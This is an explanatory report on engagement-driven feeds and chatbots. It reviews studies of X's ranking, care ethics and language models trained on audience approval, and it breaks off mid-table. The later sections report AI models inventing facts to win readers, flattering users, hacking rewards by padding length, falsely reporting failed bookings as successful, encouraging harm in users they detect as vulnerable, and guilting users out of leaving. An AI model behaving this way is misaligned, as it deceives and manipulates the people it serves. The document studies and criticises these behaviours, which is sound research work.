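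Companies already make some use of what people say they want. At a workshop cited by Milli and colleagues, 18 experts discussed seven major platforms and agreed that many of them use survey answers in their rankings, and that this can make users more likely to stay. Engagement still dominates, partly because companies have far more data on it. But they would have little reason to run the surveys if they thought they could already learn what people want from behaviour.

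### Whose values did X promote?

A user may enjoy a post, or say they want more like it, without thinking it reflects anything important to them. Epstein and colleagues looked at people's basic values instead. The mismatch between those values and the ones X promoted was much larger for Democrats than for Republicans.

| Correlation with users' own values | Democrats | Republicans |
|---|---|---|
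| Values that X promoted | −0.229 | −0.041 |
| Values that X promoted, in a repeat of the study | −0.199 | +0.037 |
| Values that users thought X promoted | +0.031 | +0.162 |

The mismatch for Democrats appeared both times. For Republicans it was close to zero and changed sign, so the claim that X's feed works against its users' values holds much better for Democrats than for users in general. Users of both parties overestimated how well the feed matched their values.

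Epstein and colleagues suggest that the heavy weight X gives to replies helps explain the gap between the parties, because Democrats tended to reply to posts at odds with their values and Republicans did not. Across X, the posts with the most likes, reposts and replies also fitted Republicans' values better, so Republicans may simply have seen fewer posts to argue with. Epstein told 404 Media that the cause could be the amount of right-wing content on X or a psychological difference between the parties, but that he didn't want to speculate too much.

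The gap may have another explanation. The researchers apparently estimated how strongly X promoted each value across users, then compared those estimates with each person's own values. If so, the negative correlation could arise even if X's software promoted the same values to everyone and ignored their replies. It promoted posts about tradition and rule conformity and demoted posts about caring and universal concern. Anyone who ranked caring far above tradition would then appear mismatched, and such people may more often be Democrats. Because the study is observational, it can't separate this explanation from the one about replies. An experiment could do so by changing the weight of replies for some users but not others.

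On 18 August 2026, Nikita Bier, X's former head of product, replied that the finding was out of date because the boost for friends' posts had since cut ragebait by an order of magnitude. He dated the change to July. The researchers collected their data in autumn 2024, so he and they could both be right.

Neither 404 Media's article nor Engadget's *Study finds X algorithm prioritizes ragebait that disproportionately impacts Democrats* reports an independent check of the tenfold fall. The Engadget writer remarked that his own feed suggested otherwise, but that is one person's feed. X's published settings include a boost for friends' posts, which supports the claim that the company made the change but doesn't show how much ragebait people saw afterwards. A proper check would need a definition of ragebait and a sample of feeds from before and after July 2026. Even if Bier's figure is correct,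 a feed with less ragebait could still promote values its users don't share.

### What care adds to satisfaction

In all these studies, readers answer questions about their own feeds. A reader can be satisfied with a feed that never shows her a friend's request for help, because she doesn't know she missed it. Care, in the sense used here, depends on whether attention serves someone's needs, not necessarily the reader's.

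Several philosophers have treated attention as a moral act, among them the French philosopher Simone Weil. In a 1942 essay on school studies, she observed that pupils told to pay attention will frown, hold their breath and stiffen their muscles, but can't say two minutes later what they were paying attention to. For Weil, attention means setting aside one's own thoughts to take in what is there. She thought that loving a neighbour meant being able to ask "What are you going through?", and that warmth of heart and pity were not enough. By her standard, a person could look at a feed for an hour without paying attention to anyone in it.

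The novelist and philosopher Iris Murdoch took the idea from Weil. In "The Idea of Perfection", an essay in *The Sovereignty of Good* (1970), she described attention as "a just and loving gaze directed upon an individual reality". Her example is a woman who thinks her son has married beneath him. She finds her daughter-in-law vulgar and childish but always behaves well towards her. Then she wonders whether she is being snobbish and jealous, decides to look again, and gradually sees the younger woman as refreshingly simple and youthful. Murdoch stipulates that the woman's behaviour never changes, but argues that she has been morally active throughout.

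No record of the woman's behaviour would show what she had done. Similarly, an engagement log would not distinguish a reader who scrolls past an opponent's post with contempt from one who pauses to wonder whether the opponent has a point. Twitter's ranking may also have made second looks like hers less likely, since the tweets it selected left readers feeling worse about the other side.

The political theorist Joan Tronto was more concerned with practical work. In *Moral Boundaries* (1993) she divided care into four stages and matched each with a quality: noticing a need (attentiveness), taking responsibility for it (responsibility), doing the work (competence), and seeing how the person receives it (responsiveness). Care can fail at any stage. A man might notice that his neighbour is ill, decide to help, and cook her a good dinner that she can't eat. Unless he finds out that she couldn't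 eat it, he will probably make the same mistake again.

Audrey Tang, Taiwan's former digital minister, and the Oxford researcher Caroline Green apply Tronto's scheme to artificial intelligence in their "6-Pack of Care" (2025). They keep her four qualities and add solidarity, which means making it easier for people to cooperate, and symbiosis, which means keeping each system local and limited in its purpose. Under this scheme, the people responsible for an AI system have to listen to those it affects before deciding what it should do, and check the results with them afterwards. These are principles for designing and governing systems, so they don't show that a feed built on them would work better. But they give attention a different purpose from the one it has in an advertising business, because attention to someone is supposed to lead to help for that person.

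### Why counting reactions can't show that a need was met

A woman might post that she needs a lift to hospital at seven on Tuesday morning and get 12 likes and three kind replies. In one version of events, a neighbour who replied drives her there. In another, each of the three assumes that one of the others will, and she misses her appointment.

The reactions are identical in both versions, so any score calculated from them must be identical too, whether a reply has a weight of 1 or 27. The same problem arises in the model by Kleinberg and colleagues, where the company saw the same behaviour in two visits of 14 posts, but the benefit was 1 in one and 7 in the other. Only information from outside the count could distinguish the two Tuesdays, and the simplest way to get it would be to ask her.

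Timing makes the problem worse, because most reactions would arrive on the day she posted, before anyone knew whether she would get to the hospital. If someone phoned her within ten minutes to offer a lift, she might delete the post, and the best outcome would produce almost no engagement. If nobody helped, she might post again, more desperately, and get more replies.

The content of replies is more informative than their number. If someone who asked for help later wrote "home safe, thank you Maria", software could infer what had happened from the thread. But many people never post an update, and if a company rewarded grateful replies, it would soon get more of them whether or not people had been helped. The thread also wouldn't include people who needed help but didn't ask for it.

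Reaction counts are still useful. Twelve likes show that at least a few people saw the post and didn't object, which may be nearly all anyone needs to know about a joke. But whether a request for help succeeds depends on what happens after the reactions, usually away from the app.

### Who is to say what people need?

Asking people what they want can also mislead, because they may describe the person they would like to be. In *Understanding the Gap Between Stated and Revealed Preferences in News Curation* (2026), young adults distinguished clearly between posts that draw engagement and posts that an ideal feed should put first. Some of their reasoning reflected concerns about what other people should see. Someone can sincerely believe that everyone should read more foreign news and still not want to read it herself. A feed built on that answer would reflect her opinions about society more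 than what she wants to read.

The participants in that study also thought about their feeds as a whole, weighing trustworthiness against relevance and looking for a balance of perspectives. Questions about single posts, like those Milli and colleagues asked, can miss this, because a person might say yes to each of ten cat pictures but be disappointed by a feed made up of all ten.

Kleinberg and colleagues count only the reflective self's preferences as the user's real ones. This is a reasonable way to study regret, but they assume an answer to a moral question. People who read about the paternity scandal enjoyed themselves more than those who read the savings tips, and that enjoyment has some value. People can also be wrong on reflection. Someone might resolve every January to give up football gossip, even though it is a harmless break from a hard job.

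A system that aims at care needs someone to decide what people need, which is harder still. Epstein and colleagues ask whether feeds should follow the values of their designers, of the average user or of each user separately. Using designers' values would give a few companies even more influence over what people see, and using the average user's values would serve minorities badly. Following each user's own values avoids both problems. When participants in *Value Alignment of Social Media Ranking Algorithms* chose which values to promote, the resulting order of posts didn't correlate with the order in their engagement feeds. But this approach could create "value echo chambers", which Epstein told 404 Media would be "a very scary and dark reality". Stanford University's *How ‘For You’ feeds amplify outrage* reports that, for much the same reason, he doesn't consider his team's tool for reranking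 feeds by stated values a cure-all. He also told 404 Media that he guessed many people do care about seeing a range of views.

Following a reader's wishes can also conflict with caring for someone else. If a man asks for fewer upsetting posts, the software might reasonably hide a friend's message saying that she can't cope. Most people would probably want to see that message, but we can only guess whether he would say so if asked about messages like hers.

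Tronto warned that people who provide care can come to think they understand others' needs better than those others do. Companies might make the same mistake on a huge scale, knowing less about each person than even a bad nurse does. Khambatta and colleagues think software could help, because it could learn each person's own ideals instead of applying one expert's idea of a good life to everybody. But the software would still be predicting what a person wants to become, and it could be wrong without the person ever noticing.

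The charge of paternalism also came up in the Los Angeles trial. Some Instagram filters altered people's faces as cosmetic surgery might. According to Lanier, experts Meta consulted concluded that these filters could harm teenage girls' self-image. Zuckerberg said removing the filters would have been "paternalistic", so Meta allowed them but didn't recommend them. A Meta employee with two teenage daughters wrote to him that she respected the decision but didn't think it was the right one.

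His compromise applies more widely. A ranked feed has to put something first, and not promoting a post overrides people's wishes much less than deleting it, because anyone who wants the post can still look for it. Few people will, which is why the choice of what to promote has so much influence. But ranking by engagement is also a choice about what to promote, so it isn't a neutral policy that care would interfere with.

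The objection is weakest when users ask for the change themselves. If a woman tells an app to show her fewer political arguments, and it does so even though she would have replied to them, the app is following her request over the preference her replies would suggest. A setting she can switch off would let her change her mind later. The objection is strongest when a company decides, without asking, that an adult would be better off not seeing something legal that she keeps choosing to read. It is much weaker for the 11-year-olds in Meta's document, since adults routinely stop children from doing things they want to keep doing.

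## What does a language model learn when it is trained to win an audience?

Developers can train a language model on audience reactions so that it writes more of whatever people choose. In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) tested whether this training makes models less honest. They concluded that it usually does, even when the prompt tells the models to stick to the facts. But in social media posts, one model invented more numbers after training and the other invented fewer.

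### Two posts and twenty readers

El and Zou, of Stanford University, trained two small open models, Qwen3-8B and Llama 3.1 8B. Each has about 8 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers that store what a model has learned. They set the models three tasks: selling products, campaigning for politicians and writing social media posts.

The experiment with posts used 1,024 news articles for training and another 1,024 for testing. The model read an article and wrote two posts about it. Its instructions were to write a post "aimed at getting the most likes, while staying faithful to the facts".

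GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, then simulated 20 readers. Each had a short biography, and many were film characters, such as Dorothy from *The Wizard of Oz* and the bitter actor from *Galaxy Quest*. The readers commented on the two posts and picked the one they would like, and the majority decided the winner.

The first training method, rejection fine-tuning, teaches the model to imitate the winners. For an article *a* and a winning output *w*, it minimises

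loss = −log P(*w* | *a*)

averaged over all the articles. P(*w* | *a*) is the probability that the model produces *w* after reading *a*, and *w* includes the reasoning the model writes before the post. If training raises this probability from 0.01 to 0.02, the loss falls from 4.6 to 3.9. The method discards the losing post.

The second method, text feedback, also trains the model to predict the readers' comments:

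loss = −log P(*w* | *a*) − λ Σ log P(*t*ᵢ | *a*, *m*₁, *m*₂)

Here *m*₁ and *m*₂ are the two posts, *t*ᵢ is reader *i*'s comment, and λ sets how much the comments count (El and Zou used 1). Each reader votes on a whole post but can say in a comment which part worked. With 20 readers, each article yields 20 comments and only one winning post, so the model is trained heavily to write like its audience.

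One training run took an hour or two on a single processor, which would be cheap enough for a small marketing firm.

### Invented numbers

After each model was trained, the simulated readers compared its posts with those of its untrained version. GPT-4o, a larger OpenAI model, checked the posts for problems.

| Model and training | Win rate against untrained version | Posts with unsupported numbers | Posts encouraging unsafe acts |
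|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, untrained | – | 1.66% | 1.60% |
| Qwen, winners only | 55.4% | 3.97% | 1.69% |
| Qwen, winners and comments | 57.5% | 4.79% | 1.86% |
| Llama, untrained | – | 7.78% | 0.98% |
| Llama, winners only | 52.8% | 6.64% | 1.24% |
| Llama, winners and comments | 52.4% | 5.53% | 1.37% |

After training on both winners and comments, Qwen's win rate rose to 7.5 points above an even split. Its posts with unsupported numbers increased from about 17 in 1,024 to 49, which the paper's abstract reports as a 188.6 per cent increase in "disinformation". Llama also won more often, but its posts with unsupported numbers fell from about 80 to 57. A summary in the AI newsletter The Batch (*Agents Go Shopping, Intelligence Redefined, Better Text in Pictures*) covers only Qwen, so it omits Llama's improvement.

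"Disinformation" is also a strong word for what El and Zou measured. They had GPT-4o check only whether a post introduced numbers or quantitative claims that were missing from the article. In their example, an article reported at least 78 deaths in a bombing in Quetta, Pakistan, and the trained model wrote that the bomb had killed 80. The check would catch that, but it would miss an invented quotation or a false accusation. It would also flag a correct figure that the model had learned elsewhere.

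Invented numbers can explain less than a third of Qwen's gain in win rate. Even if every post containing one won all its votes instead of half, those posts would add only about 2.4 points. El and Zou didn't establish what caused the rest, but they suggest that models trained on comments may partly pick up the audience's own style, which the audience then prefers.

The experiment also didn't measure anger in the posts, so it is better evidence about truth than about outrage. The closest measure was in the election task, where GPT-4o checked campaign statements for charged populist phrases such as "take back" and "the system is broken". When training included comments, the share of Qwen's statements containing such language rose from 26.7 to 29.9 per cent, and Llama's rose from 23.0 to 25.0 per cent. Unsupported numbers also became more common in both models' statements, and both models won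 more votes.

Misleading sales pitches were rare throughout, but the same training raised their share from 0.91 to 1.27 per cent for Qwen and from 2.28 to 2.60 per cent for Llama. In one pitch, a trained model described a watch case as silicone, although the product description did not list the material.

### How much of this is noise?

Many of these changes involve only a few texts. Llama's misleading pitches, for instance, rose from about 23 to 27. A rough test that treats each text as independent suggests that chance could explain any single increase in the sales and election tasks, but not Qwen's increase in unsupported numbers on social media.

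El and Zou repeated their experiments with a second simulated audience, whose members they described only by age, sex, education, income and whether they lived in a city. Misleading pitches and populist language increased, as they had for both models and both methods with the first audience. The results for social media were less consistent. Qwen's rate of unsupported numbers rose from 2.70 to 4.79 per cent when it learned from winners and comments, but fell to 2.38 per cent when it learned from winners alone. Llama's rate fell with both methods.

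The untrained models' rates also differed between the two experiments. Qwen's was 1.66 per cent in the first and 2.70 per cent in the second, while Llama's was 7.78 and 5.86 per cent. The prompt for writing posts doesn't describe the readers, so changing the audience shouldn't have affected an untrained model. Llama's rate therefore varied by almost two points without any training, and the fall after training was only slightly larger.

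GPT-4o's judgements add more uncertainty. People checked 20 of its verdicts on unsupported numbers in social media posts and agreed with 18. That is reassuring, but 20 verdicts are too few to detect an error rate of 1 or 2 per cent, which would matter a lot when the rates being compared are this low.

The abstract also makes the trade-off between winning and honesty look neater than it is. It pairs a 6.3 per cent gain in sales with a 14 per cent rise in deceptive marketing, but in the full results the gain came from Llama trained on winners alone, and the rise came from Llama trained on comments as well. For elections, the abstract combines Llama's gain in votes with Qwen's increases in disinformation and populism.

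### Why telling the model to be truthful didn't work

The prompt gave the model two goals, to get likes and to stay faithful to the facts, but the training rewarded only the first. The simulated readers saw the two posts without the article, so they could not tell a real death toll from an invented one. When a post with an invented number won, the training made the whole post more likely, including the number. The post also became a training example of responding to the instruction to stay faithful to the facts with an invented number.

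Copying winners can't fully explain Qwen's results, though. If 2 per cent of posts contained an invented number, 100 pairs of posts would include four such posts. Even if all four won, they would make up only 4 per cent of the winners, so a model that imitated the winners perfectly would at most double its rate of invention. Qwen's rate rose 2.4-fold with the first method and 2.9-fold with the second.

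One possible explanation is that the 1.66 per cent starting rate was unusually low, as the second experiment suggests. Qwen may also have learned a more general habit, such as writing vividly and specifically, and invented details to do so. Or fine-tuning might have made it less accurate whichever posts it learned from. Qwen's sales pitches somewhat support this last explanation. After training on winners alone, it won 50.1 per cent of its contests, almost a tie, but its misleading pitches increased from about 9 to 15.

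El and Zou compared trained models only with untrained ones, so they couldn't separate these explanations. A third model, trained on posts chosen at random, would show how much of the change came from rewarding winners.

### When the audience is human

Real readers might react worse to made-up claims than simulated ones do, because some of them know the facts. El and Zou raise this possibility but checked their results with people only in the sales task. In that task, 38 people compared pitches for 49 products and chose the trained Llama model's version in 520 of 925 cases, or 56.2 per cent. The simulated customers had chosen it 55.9 per cent of the time.

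The close match suggests that simulated customers can predict which pitches people prefer. The evidence is a little weaker than the reported significance level implies, because El and Zou treated all 925 choices as independent even though the same people judged many products. The test also can't show that people fell for false claims, because if 2.6 per cent of the trained model's pitches were misleading, only about one of the 49 in the test would have been misleading.

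Nobody ran a similar check on the posts. The simulated readers had to like one of two posts about the same story, whereas someone scrolling through a feed can ignore both. A win rate of 57.5 per cent is therefore not the "7.5% engagement boost" that the abstract describes. Simulated users may also be more extreme than real ones. *Generative Exaggeration in LLM Social Agents* (2025) gave models a user's past comments to imitate and found that nearly all of them tended to write replies more toxic than that user's typical posts.

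The evidence on human audiences is much better for political persuasion. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, had 76,977 British adults discuss political issues with AI models that tried to change their minds. The researchers used 56,283 conversations to train a separate model to predict which replies would shift people's opinions. In one experiment, versions of Llama with 8 billion and 405 billion parameters generated at least 12 replies at each turn, and the separate model picked the one it predicted would be most persuasive.

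Across the two sizes of Llama, choosing among draft replies raised the persuasive effect by 2.32 percentage points and lowered the share of accurate claims by 2.22 points. The models that wrote the drafts had not changed, so the selection alone reduced accuracy.

Hackenburg and colleagues also fine-tuned the Llama models on about 9,000 of the most persuasive conversations. This is the closest equivalent to El and Zou's imitation of winners, but it made the models 4.89 points more accurate and not clearly more persuasive. This may be because stronger models had conducted some of those conversations and so gave the Llama models better examples to follow.

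Inaccuracy seems to have been a by-product of making more claims. When models packed their replies with facts and figures, they were more persuasive but made more mistakes. When researchers told a March 2025 version of GPT-4o to rely on information, it made more than 25 checkable claims per conversation, of which 62 per cent were accurate, compared with 78 per cent under other instructions. Telling the largest Llama model to make things up made it less accurate but no more persuasive.

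Telling a model to appeal to people's moral values worked worse than simply telling it to be as persuasive as it could. So for this audience, making many claims was more persuasive than making moral appeals. In the most persuasive combination of model, training and instructions, an average conversation contained 22.1 claims, of which 29.7 per cent were inaccurate. That is between six and seven inaccurate claims per conversation, compared with about one in the average condition.

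These participants were paid, and the researchers doubt that people would choose such demanding conversations outside a study. A post with 22 claims might persuade anyone who finished it and still do badly in a feed.

### Training on real clicks

Companies already train models on what real users do. *Improving Generative Ad Text on Facebook using Reinforcement Learning* (Jiang, Nikulkov and colleagues, 2025) describes how Meta did this for a tool that suggests alternative wordings to its advertisers. Meta collected past advertisements that differed only in their text and trained a scoring model on which version got more clicks. It then used reinforcement learning, in which the language model writes drafts, the scoring model rates them, and training makes highly rated drafts more likely.

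Meta tested the new model for ten weeks in early 2024 with 34,849 American advertisers. Advertisers using it got a click rate of about 3.3 per cent, compared with 3.1 per cent for those whose model had learned by imitating good advertisements. The relative increase was 6.7 per cent (95 per cent confidence interval roughly 0.7 to 13 per cent). Jiang and colleagues' main results cover clicks and how much advertisers used the tool, but not whether the advertisements were accurate.

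Advertisers had to approve each text before it ran. They knew the product and could reject a false claim, but they would also profit from an exaggeration that increased sales. Meta trained the model only once, on old advertisements. To complete the optimisation loop, it would have to keep retraining the model on how well its own texts performed, which Jiang and colleagues propose as a next step.

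They also had to penalise long drafts, because the model tended to write too much. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, describes exploiting style, especially length, as the most common way for models to raise their scores without doing the job better. Models learn that longer answers score higher whether or not they are more accurate. The survey also covers sycophancy, or telling users what they want to hear, which matters more for chatbots that talk to one person.

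A system built by Kuaishou, a Chinese video company, comes closer to the problem El and Zou were studying. *PushGen* (Bie, Cao and colleagues, 2025) describes how the system writes the notifications that bring people back to the company's app. Kuaishou sent small groups of users different notifications for the same video and trained a model to predict which would get more clicks. The model was right about 74 per cent of the time. The system now writes several notifications for each video and sends the one predicted to get the most clicks. These notifications got 14 per cent more clicks than those from the company's previous AI system, and the number of daily users rose by 0.067 per cent.

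Bie and colleagues also explored training the writing model directly on predicted clicks. They noticed that people clicked much more often on notifications that mentioned celebrities or specific numbers. They warned that reinforcement learning can exaggerate this preference until the model writes things that aren't in the video. They called this unacceptable and kept the system that only chooses among drafts.

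The engineers don't report how often the model invented things, so this is a warning rather than a measurement. But they work with a real audience, and they describe the same kind of detail that Qwen invented. Kuaishou's solution may not be enough, because choosing among drafts also made Hackenburg and colleagues' models less accurate.

Likes can serve the same purpose as clicks. *Successive Training Stages and Large Language Model Persuasion* (2026) describes earlier work in which researchers searched 180 million promotional tweets for pairs that the same author had posted close together, with similar meanings but very different numbers of likes. Like Meta's and Kuaishou's comparisons, these pairs help separate the effect of the wording from the effects of the author and topic. The researchers used this method to make a model more persuasive than systems such as GPT-4.

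### Ragebait without training

A person can get infuriating posts from a language model without training it. They can ask for one, see how many replies it gets and ask for something angrier, so the person adjusts to the audience while the model stays unchanged. *AI generation of rage bait* (2025), published in *New Media & Society*, uses case studies of online communities to examine how people's use of AI tools for engagement contributes to harms such as online abuse. Case studies can show how this happens, but not how common it is or whether AI-written ragebait draws more replies than human-written ragebait.

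A researcher quoted by De Witte (2025) interviewed online creators and found that unstable income and the pressure to keep posting had left many of them exhausted and depressed. Creators who chase views tend to look for other income eventually, and new creators replace them with equally inflammatory posts. A language model doesn't burn out, so it could remove one of the few natural limits on how much ragebait a single account produces.

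No one seems to have published measurements of a news publisher or an influence operation training a model on live reactions to its posts. Such groups have little reason to publish their results, so some may be doing it without reporting it.

A post can also be appealing without being angry. In *Prosocial Persuasion at Scale?* (2026), donation appeals written by language models drew somewhat more engagement than appeals written by people (0.20 standard deviations). The models' appeals did worse when personalised with false details about the reader. The charity's cause limited what the models could write about, which may be why optimising for engagement did no obvious harm.

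### Larger models and other rewards

El and Zou's models are very small by 2026 standards, and larger ones might be less affected by the pressure or better at exploiting it. The researchers also trained GPT-4o-mini to write posts for the first audience. Its win rate rose by 1.7 points with one method and fell by 1 point with the other, but they didn't report whether it became less honest. OpenAI refused to let them fine-tune the model on election material but allowed the sales and social media tasks.

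Most later tests of larger models don't train them to win an audience. *MemeEconomy* (2026) put ten models under simulated economic pressure, and misaligned behaviour rose in all ten, by an average of 14.8 percentage points on its measure. The increase was 8 points for Qwen3-8B, one of the models El and Zou used, and 26 points for a version of Qwen3 with 235 billion parameters. *Emergent Misaligned Communication in Long-Horizon Multi-Agent LLM Commerce* (2026) compares 12 advanced models working alone and among rivals, also without this kind of training. Neither study replicates El and Zou's experiment, but *MemeEconomy* gives little reason to expect that greater size alone would solve the problem.

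Developers could instead change what they reward. *RLNVR* (2025), a proposal for training models on real engagement, warns that a model rewarded only for engagement may learn to write sensational posts or clickbait. The proposal adds human review, scores for quality and penalties for repetitiveness. El and Zou suggest running checks like theirs during training and suppressing whatever they catch.

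Some evidence suggests that a different reward can help. In the simulated marketplace of *Agent Bazaar* (2026), reinforcement learning raised a 9-billion-parameter model's score for "economic alignment" from 0.47 to 0.79. The trained model outscored all 19 other models, including much larger commercial ones such as GPT 5.4 (0.38). But these scores compare models in a market and don't measure honesty towards readers.

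When developers use a check as a reward, the model can learn to get around it. If they penalised a model for every unsupported number, it could leave out numbers and invent quotations instead. Its score on El and Zou's measure of disinformation would then improve, but its posts would be no more truthful.

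## How do chatbots hold the attention of one person?

An angry post can do well in a feed even if most readers dislike it, because replies from a few combative readers can raise its ranking for everyone. A chatbot usually talks with only one person, so if it infuriates them, they can close the app and nobody else is there to reply.

The blog post *Outrage for groups, adoration for individuals* proposes that outrage holds a group's attention, but that people avoid anyone who keeps provoking them in private, so chatbots hold individuals by telling them they're brilliant. The post has no data of its own. Research on chatbots supports part of the idea, since people tend to prefer a chatbot that takes their side. But a warm tone seems to matter less than agreement, and curiosity can keep people talking after they have tried to leave.

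### How approval shapes a chatbot

Companies can learn what users like from thumbs-up buttons, choices between two answers, and how often people come back. They can use these measures as a reward in training, or to choose which version of a model to release.

In an invented example, a man asks a chatbot whether he was right to walk out of his sister's wedding after an argument. A candid reply suggests that he apologise, while a flattering one praises him for standing up for himself. The company scores each reply from 0 to 1 for quality and for how likely he is to approve of it, then combines the scores:

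reward = (1 − *w*) × quality + *w* × approval

| Reply | Quality | Approval | Reward if *w* = 0.2 | Reward if *w* = 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Candid | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.74 | 0.68 |
| Flattering | 0.6 | 0.9 | 0.66 | 0.72 |

The flattering reply scores higher once *w* exceeds one third. Training would then make similar replies more likely, even though the company never intended to reward flattery and still gives most of the weight to quality.

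### The update that OpenAI withdrew

Something like this seems to have happened to ChatGPT in April 2025, when OpenAI updated GPT-4o, the model behind it. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

OpenAI's update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial, including an added reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that together the changes weakened its main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. It called this an early assessment and did not publish the weights or the separate effect of each change, so the ratings are a likely but unproven cause.

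The update did well in OpenAI's automated tests, and the small group of users who tried it liked it. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but the launch process included no specific test for sycophancy. OpenAI released the update because users had responded well, a decision it later called "the wrong call". Users' approval had also influenced the model's training, so relying on it again for the release decision was a poor way to catch training mistakes.

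OpenAI began releasing the GPT‑4o update on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday it could see that something was wrong, and that night it changed the model's standing instructions. On Monday it started restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, according to *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI's first account of the episode.

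In that account, OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and would give much more weight to long-term satisfaction. It later promised to test for sycophancy before launches and to block a release over concerns about a model's behaviour, even if users seemed to like the model. Measuring satisfaction over a longer period will help only if people come to regret being flattered.

### Learning whom to manipulate

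Five months before the update, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, had shown in simulation that training on users' ratings can produce worse things than flattery. They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model that already had safety training. Other language models played the users and rated its replies. The researchers retrained the model on the best-rated and worst-rated conversations, collected new ones and repeated the cycle. It learned different tricks in four settings:

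- **Therapy:** it encouraged users who wanted to take drugs, steal or become violent.
- **Bookings:** it claimed that a failed booking had succeeded, or tried to talk the user out of the trip.
- **Advice:** it left out the risks when users were unsure whether to try something harmful.
- **Politics:** it agreed strongly with users' opinions, however extreme.

In these tests, every simulated user gave ratings that the model could exploit. The researchers thought this was unrealistic for therapy, so they repeated the therapy test with only 2 per cent of users rewarding harmful encouragement. The model learned to recognise those users from their background descriptions and encourage them, while giving everyone else appropriate advice. Many of the descriptions implied that the person was gullible or dependent on the chatbot, but the result held without that clue.

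Targeting vulnerable users raises a chatbot's average rating because it doesn't lower the ratings from other users. Suppose good advice earns 1 point from ordinary users and −1 from the vulnerable 2 per cent, and harmful advice earns the reverse. Giving everyone good advice averages 0.96 points. Giving harmful advice only to the vulnerable users raises the average to 1. A company watching its average rating would hardly notice the difference, but training would still push the model towards targeting.

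The usual safeguards didn't work well. After training in which 2 per cent of users were vulnerable, the model scored about the same as before on standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity. Adding safety examples to the training data improved scores on such tests but did little to reduce the harmful encouragement, even when the examples made up to three-quarters of the data. Williams and colleagues had another model remove harmful conversations before each round of training. This helped in some settings, but in the booking task the model stopped lying and learned to steer users away from booking instead, which is harder to detect.

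The researchers simulated all the users and wrote the instructions that made some of them reward harm. They argue that the results matter if even a small minority of real people rate chatbots this way. OpenAI's experience has since supported their broader concern about user ratings, but it is not evidence of targeting. The company noticed the problem within days, perhaps because the update flattered people in general. An update that manipulated only 2 per cent of ChatGPT's users at the time would have affected 10 million people, and the average ratings might have looked normal.

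### Taking the user's side

Earlier tests of sycophancy mostly checked whether a model agreed with false statements, such as "Nice is the capital of France". Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, studied "social sycophancy", in which a model affirms the user's actions or self-image. A chatbot can flatter users this way even while contradicting them, for example by telling someone who writes "I think I did something wrong" that they did what was right for them.

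Cheng and colleagues gave 11 models thousands of prompts and measured how often the models endorsed what the user had done or planned to do. In one example, described by both Fortune (2026) and The Decoder, a user had hung rubbish on a tree in a park without bins and asked whether that was all right. A popular human answer on Reddit explained that the park expects visitors to take their rubbish home.

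| Prompts | Endorsed by people | Endorsed by models, on average |
|---|---|---|
| 3,027 requests for advice | 39% | about 87% |
| 2,000 Reddit posts by people whom readers had judged to be in the wrong | 0% | 51% |
| 6,560 statements about potentially harmful actions | – | 47% |

The researchers' headline figure is that models endorsed users' actions "49% more often" than people did. The gap is in percentage points, so the models endorsed users more than twice as often as people did, rather than the rise from 39 to 58 per cent that the wording suggests. On requests for advice, the gap ranged from 38 points for the lowest model to 55 for the highest, according to The Decoder.

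For requests for advice, the percentages count only replies that clearly endorsed or rejected the user's actions, which for a typical model was 885 of the 3,027. The researchers report the same pattern when they count the other replies in different ways. The table shows a zero because they selected only posts whose writers Reddit's readers had condemned. The human advice came from newspaper-style columnists and popular Reddit answers, and it may be blunter than a friend's advice.

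The problem did not begin or end with the update OpenAI withdrew. In a preprint of the study, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) report testing a version of GPT-4o from November 2024, before that update, and GPT-5, released in August 2025, after it. Every model in the study scored at least 38 points above people on requests for advice. All 11 models are now more than a year old, so newer ones may do better.

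Cheng and colleagues then ran three experiments with 2,405 Americans. In two of them, participants imagined being the person at fault in a dispute and read a reply that either supported or criticised them. In the third, they discussed a real conflict from their own lives with a version of GPT-4o over eight rounds.

| Effect of a supportive reply (7-point scales) | Felt they were in the right | Willing to repair the relationship |
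|---|---|---|
| Imagined dispute, varying the tone | +2.04 | −1.45 |
| Imagined dispute, varying the stated source | +1.53 | −1.03 |
| Live chat about a real conflict | +1.04 | −0.49 |

People rated the quality of the supportive replies 9 to 15 per cent higher. In the live chat, they also said they were 13 per cent more likely to use the chatbot again. A warm, chatty tone did not clearly change how they judged the dispute or whether they wanted to return. People trusted a reply less when told it came from an AI, but it influenced their judgement just as much. The appeal may therefore come from agreement rather than adoration, since a chatbot that agrees with someone in a flat, mechanical tone can have much the same effect.

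These experiments had no neutral chatbot for comparison. The researchers had reason to avoid one, because people often took neutral replies as approval. In the live chat, they told one version to treat the user's actions as justified and the other to treat them as "unreasonable, unjustified, and morally unacceptable", so some of the preference for the first may be dislike of the second. No one established who was at fault in the participants' real conflicts, so some of those who felt more in the right may have been correct.

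### Saying goodbye to a companion

Companion apps such as Replika and Character.ai offer chatbots as friends or romantic partners. Some users say goodbye before they leave, which gives the app a chance to stop them from going. In *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025) tested six apps. They ran 200 conversations with each app, having GPT-4o play the user for four exchanges and then sending a goodbye. The abstract calls these "real farewells", but no human users took part in this test.

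Five of the six apps tested responded manipulatively to an average of 37.4 per cent of goodbyes, ranging from 13.5 per cent for Chai to 59 per cent for PolyBuzz. Their chatbots made the user feel guilty, hinted at something the user would miss, or ignored the goodbye. The sixth app, Flourish, focuses on wellbeing and never did this, so using a language model doesn't make such replies unavoidable. The test can't show whether the other companies designed or trained their chatbots to do this. The models may have picked up some of the behaviour from fiction and role-play.

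To test whether the tactics work, the researchers had 1,161 adults chat with a companion chatbot for 15 minutes and then send a goodbye. After that, they could leave or keep chatting for up to ten minutes.

| Chatbot's reply to the goodbye | Messages sent afterwards | Seconds stayed |
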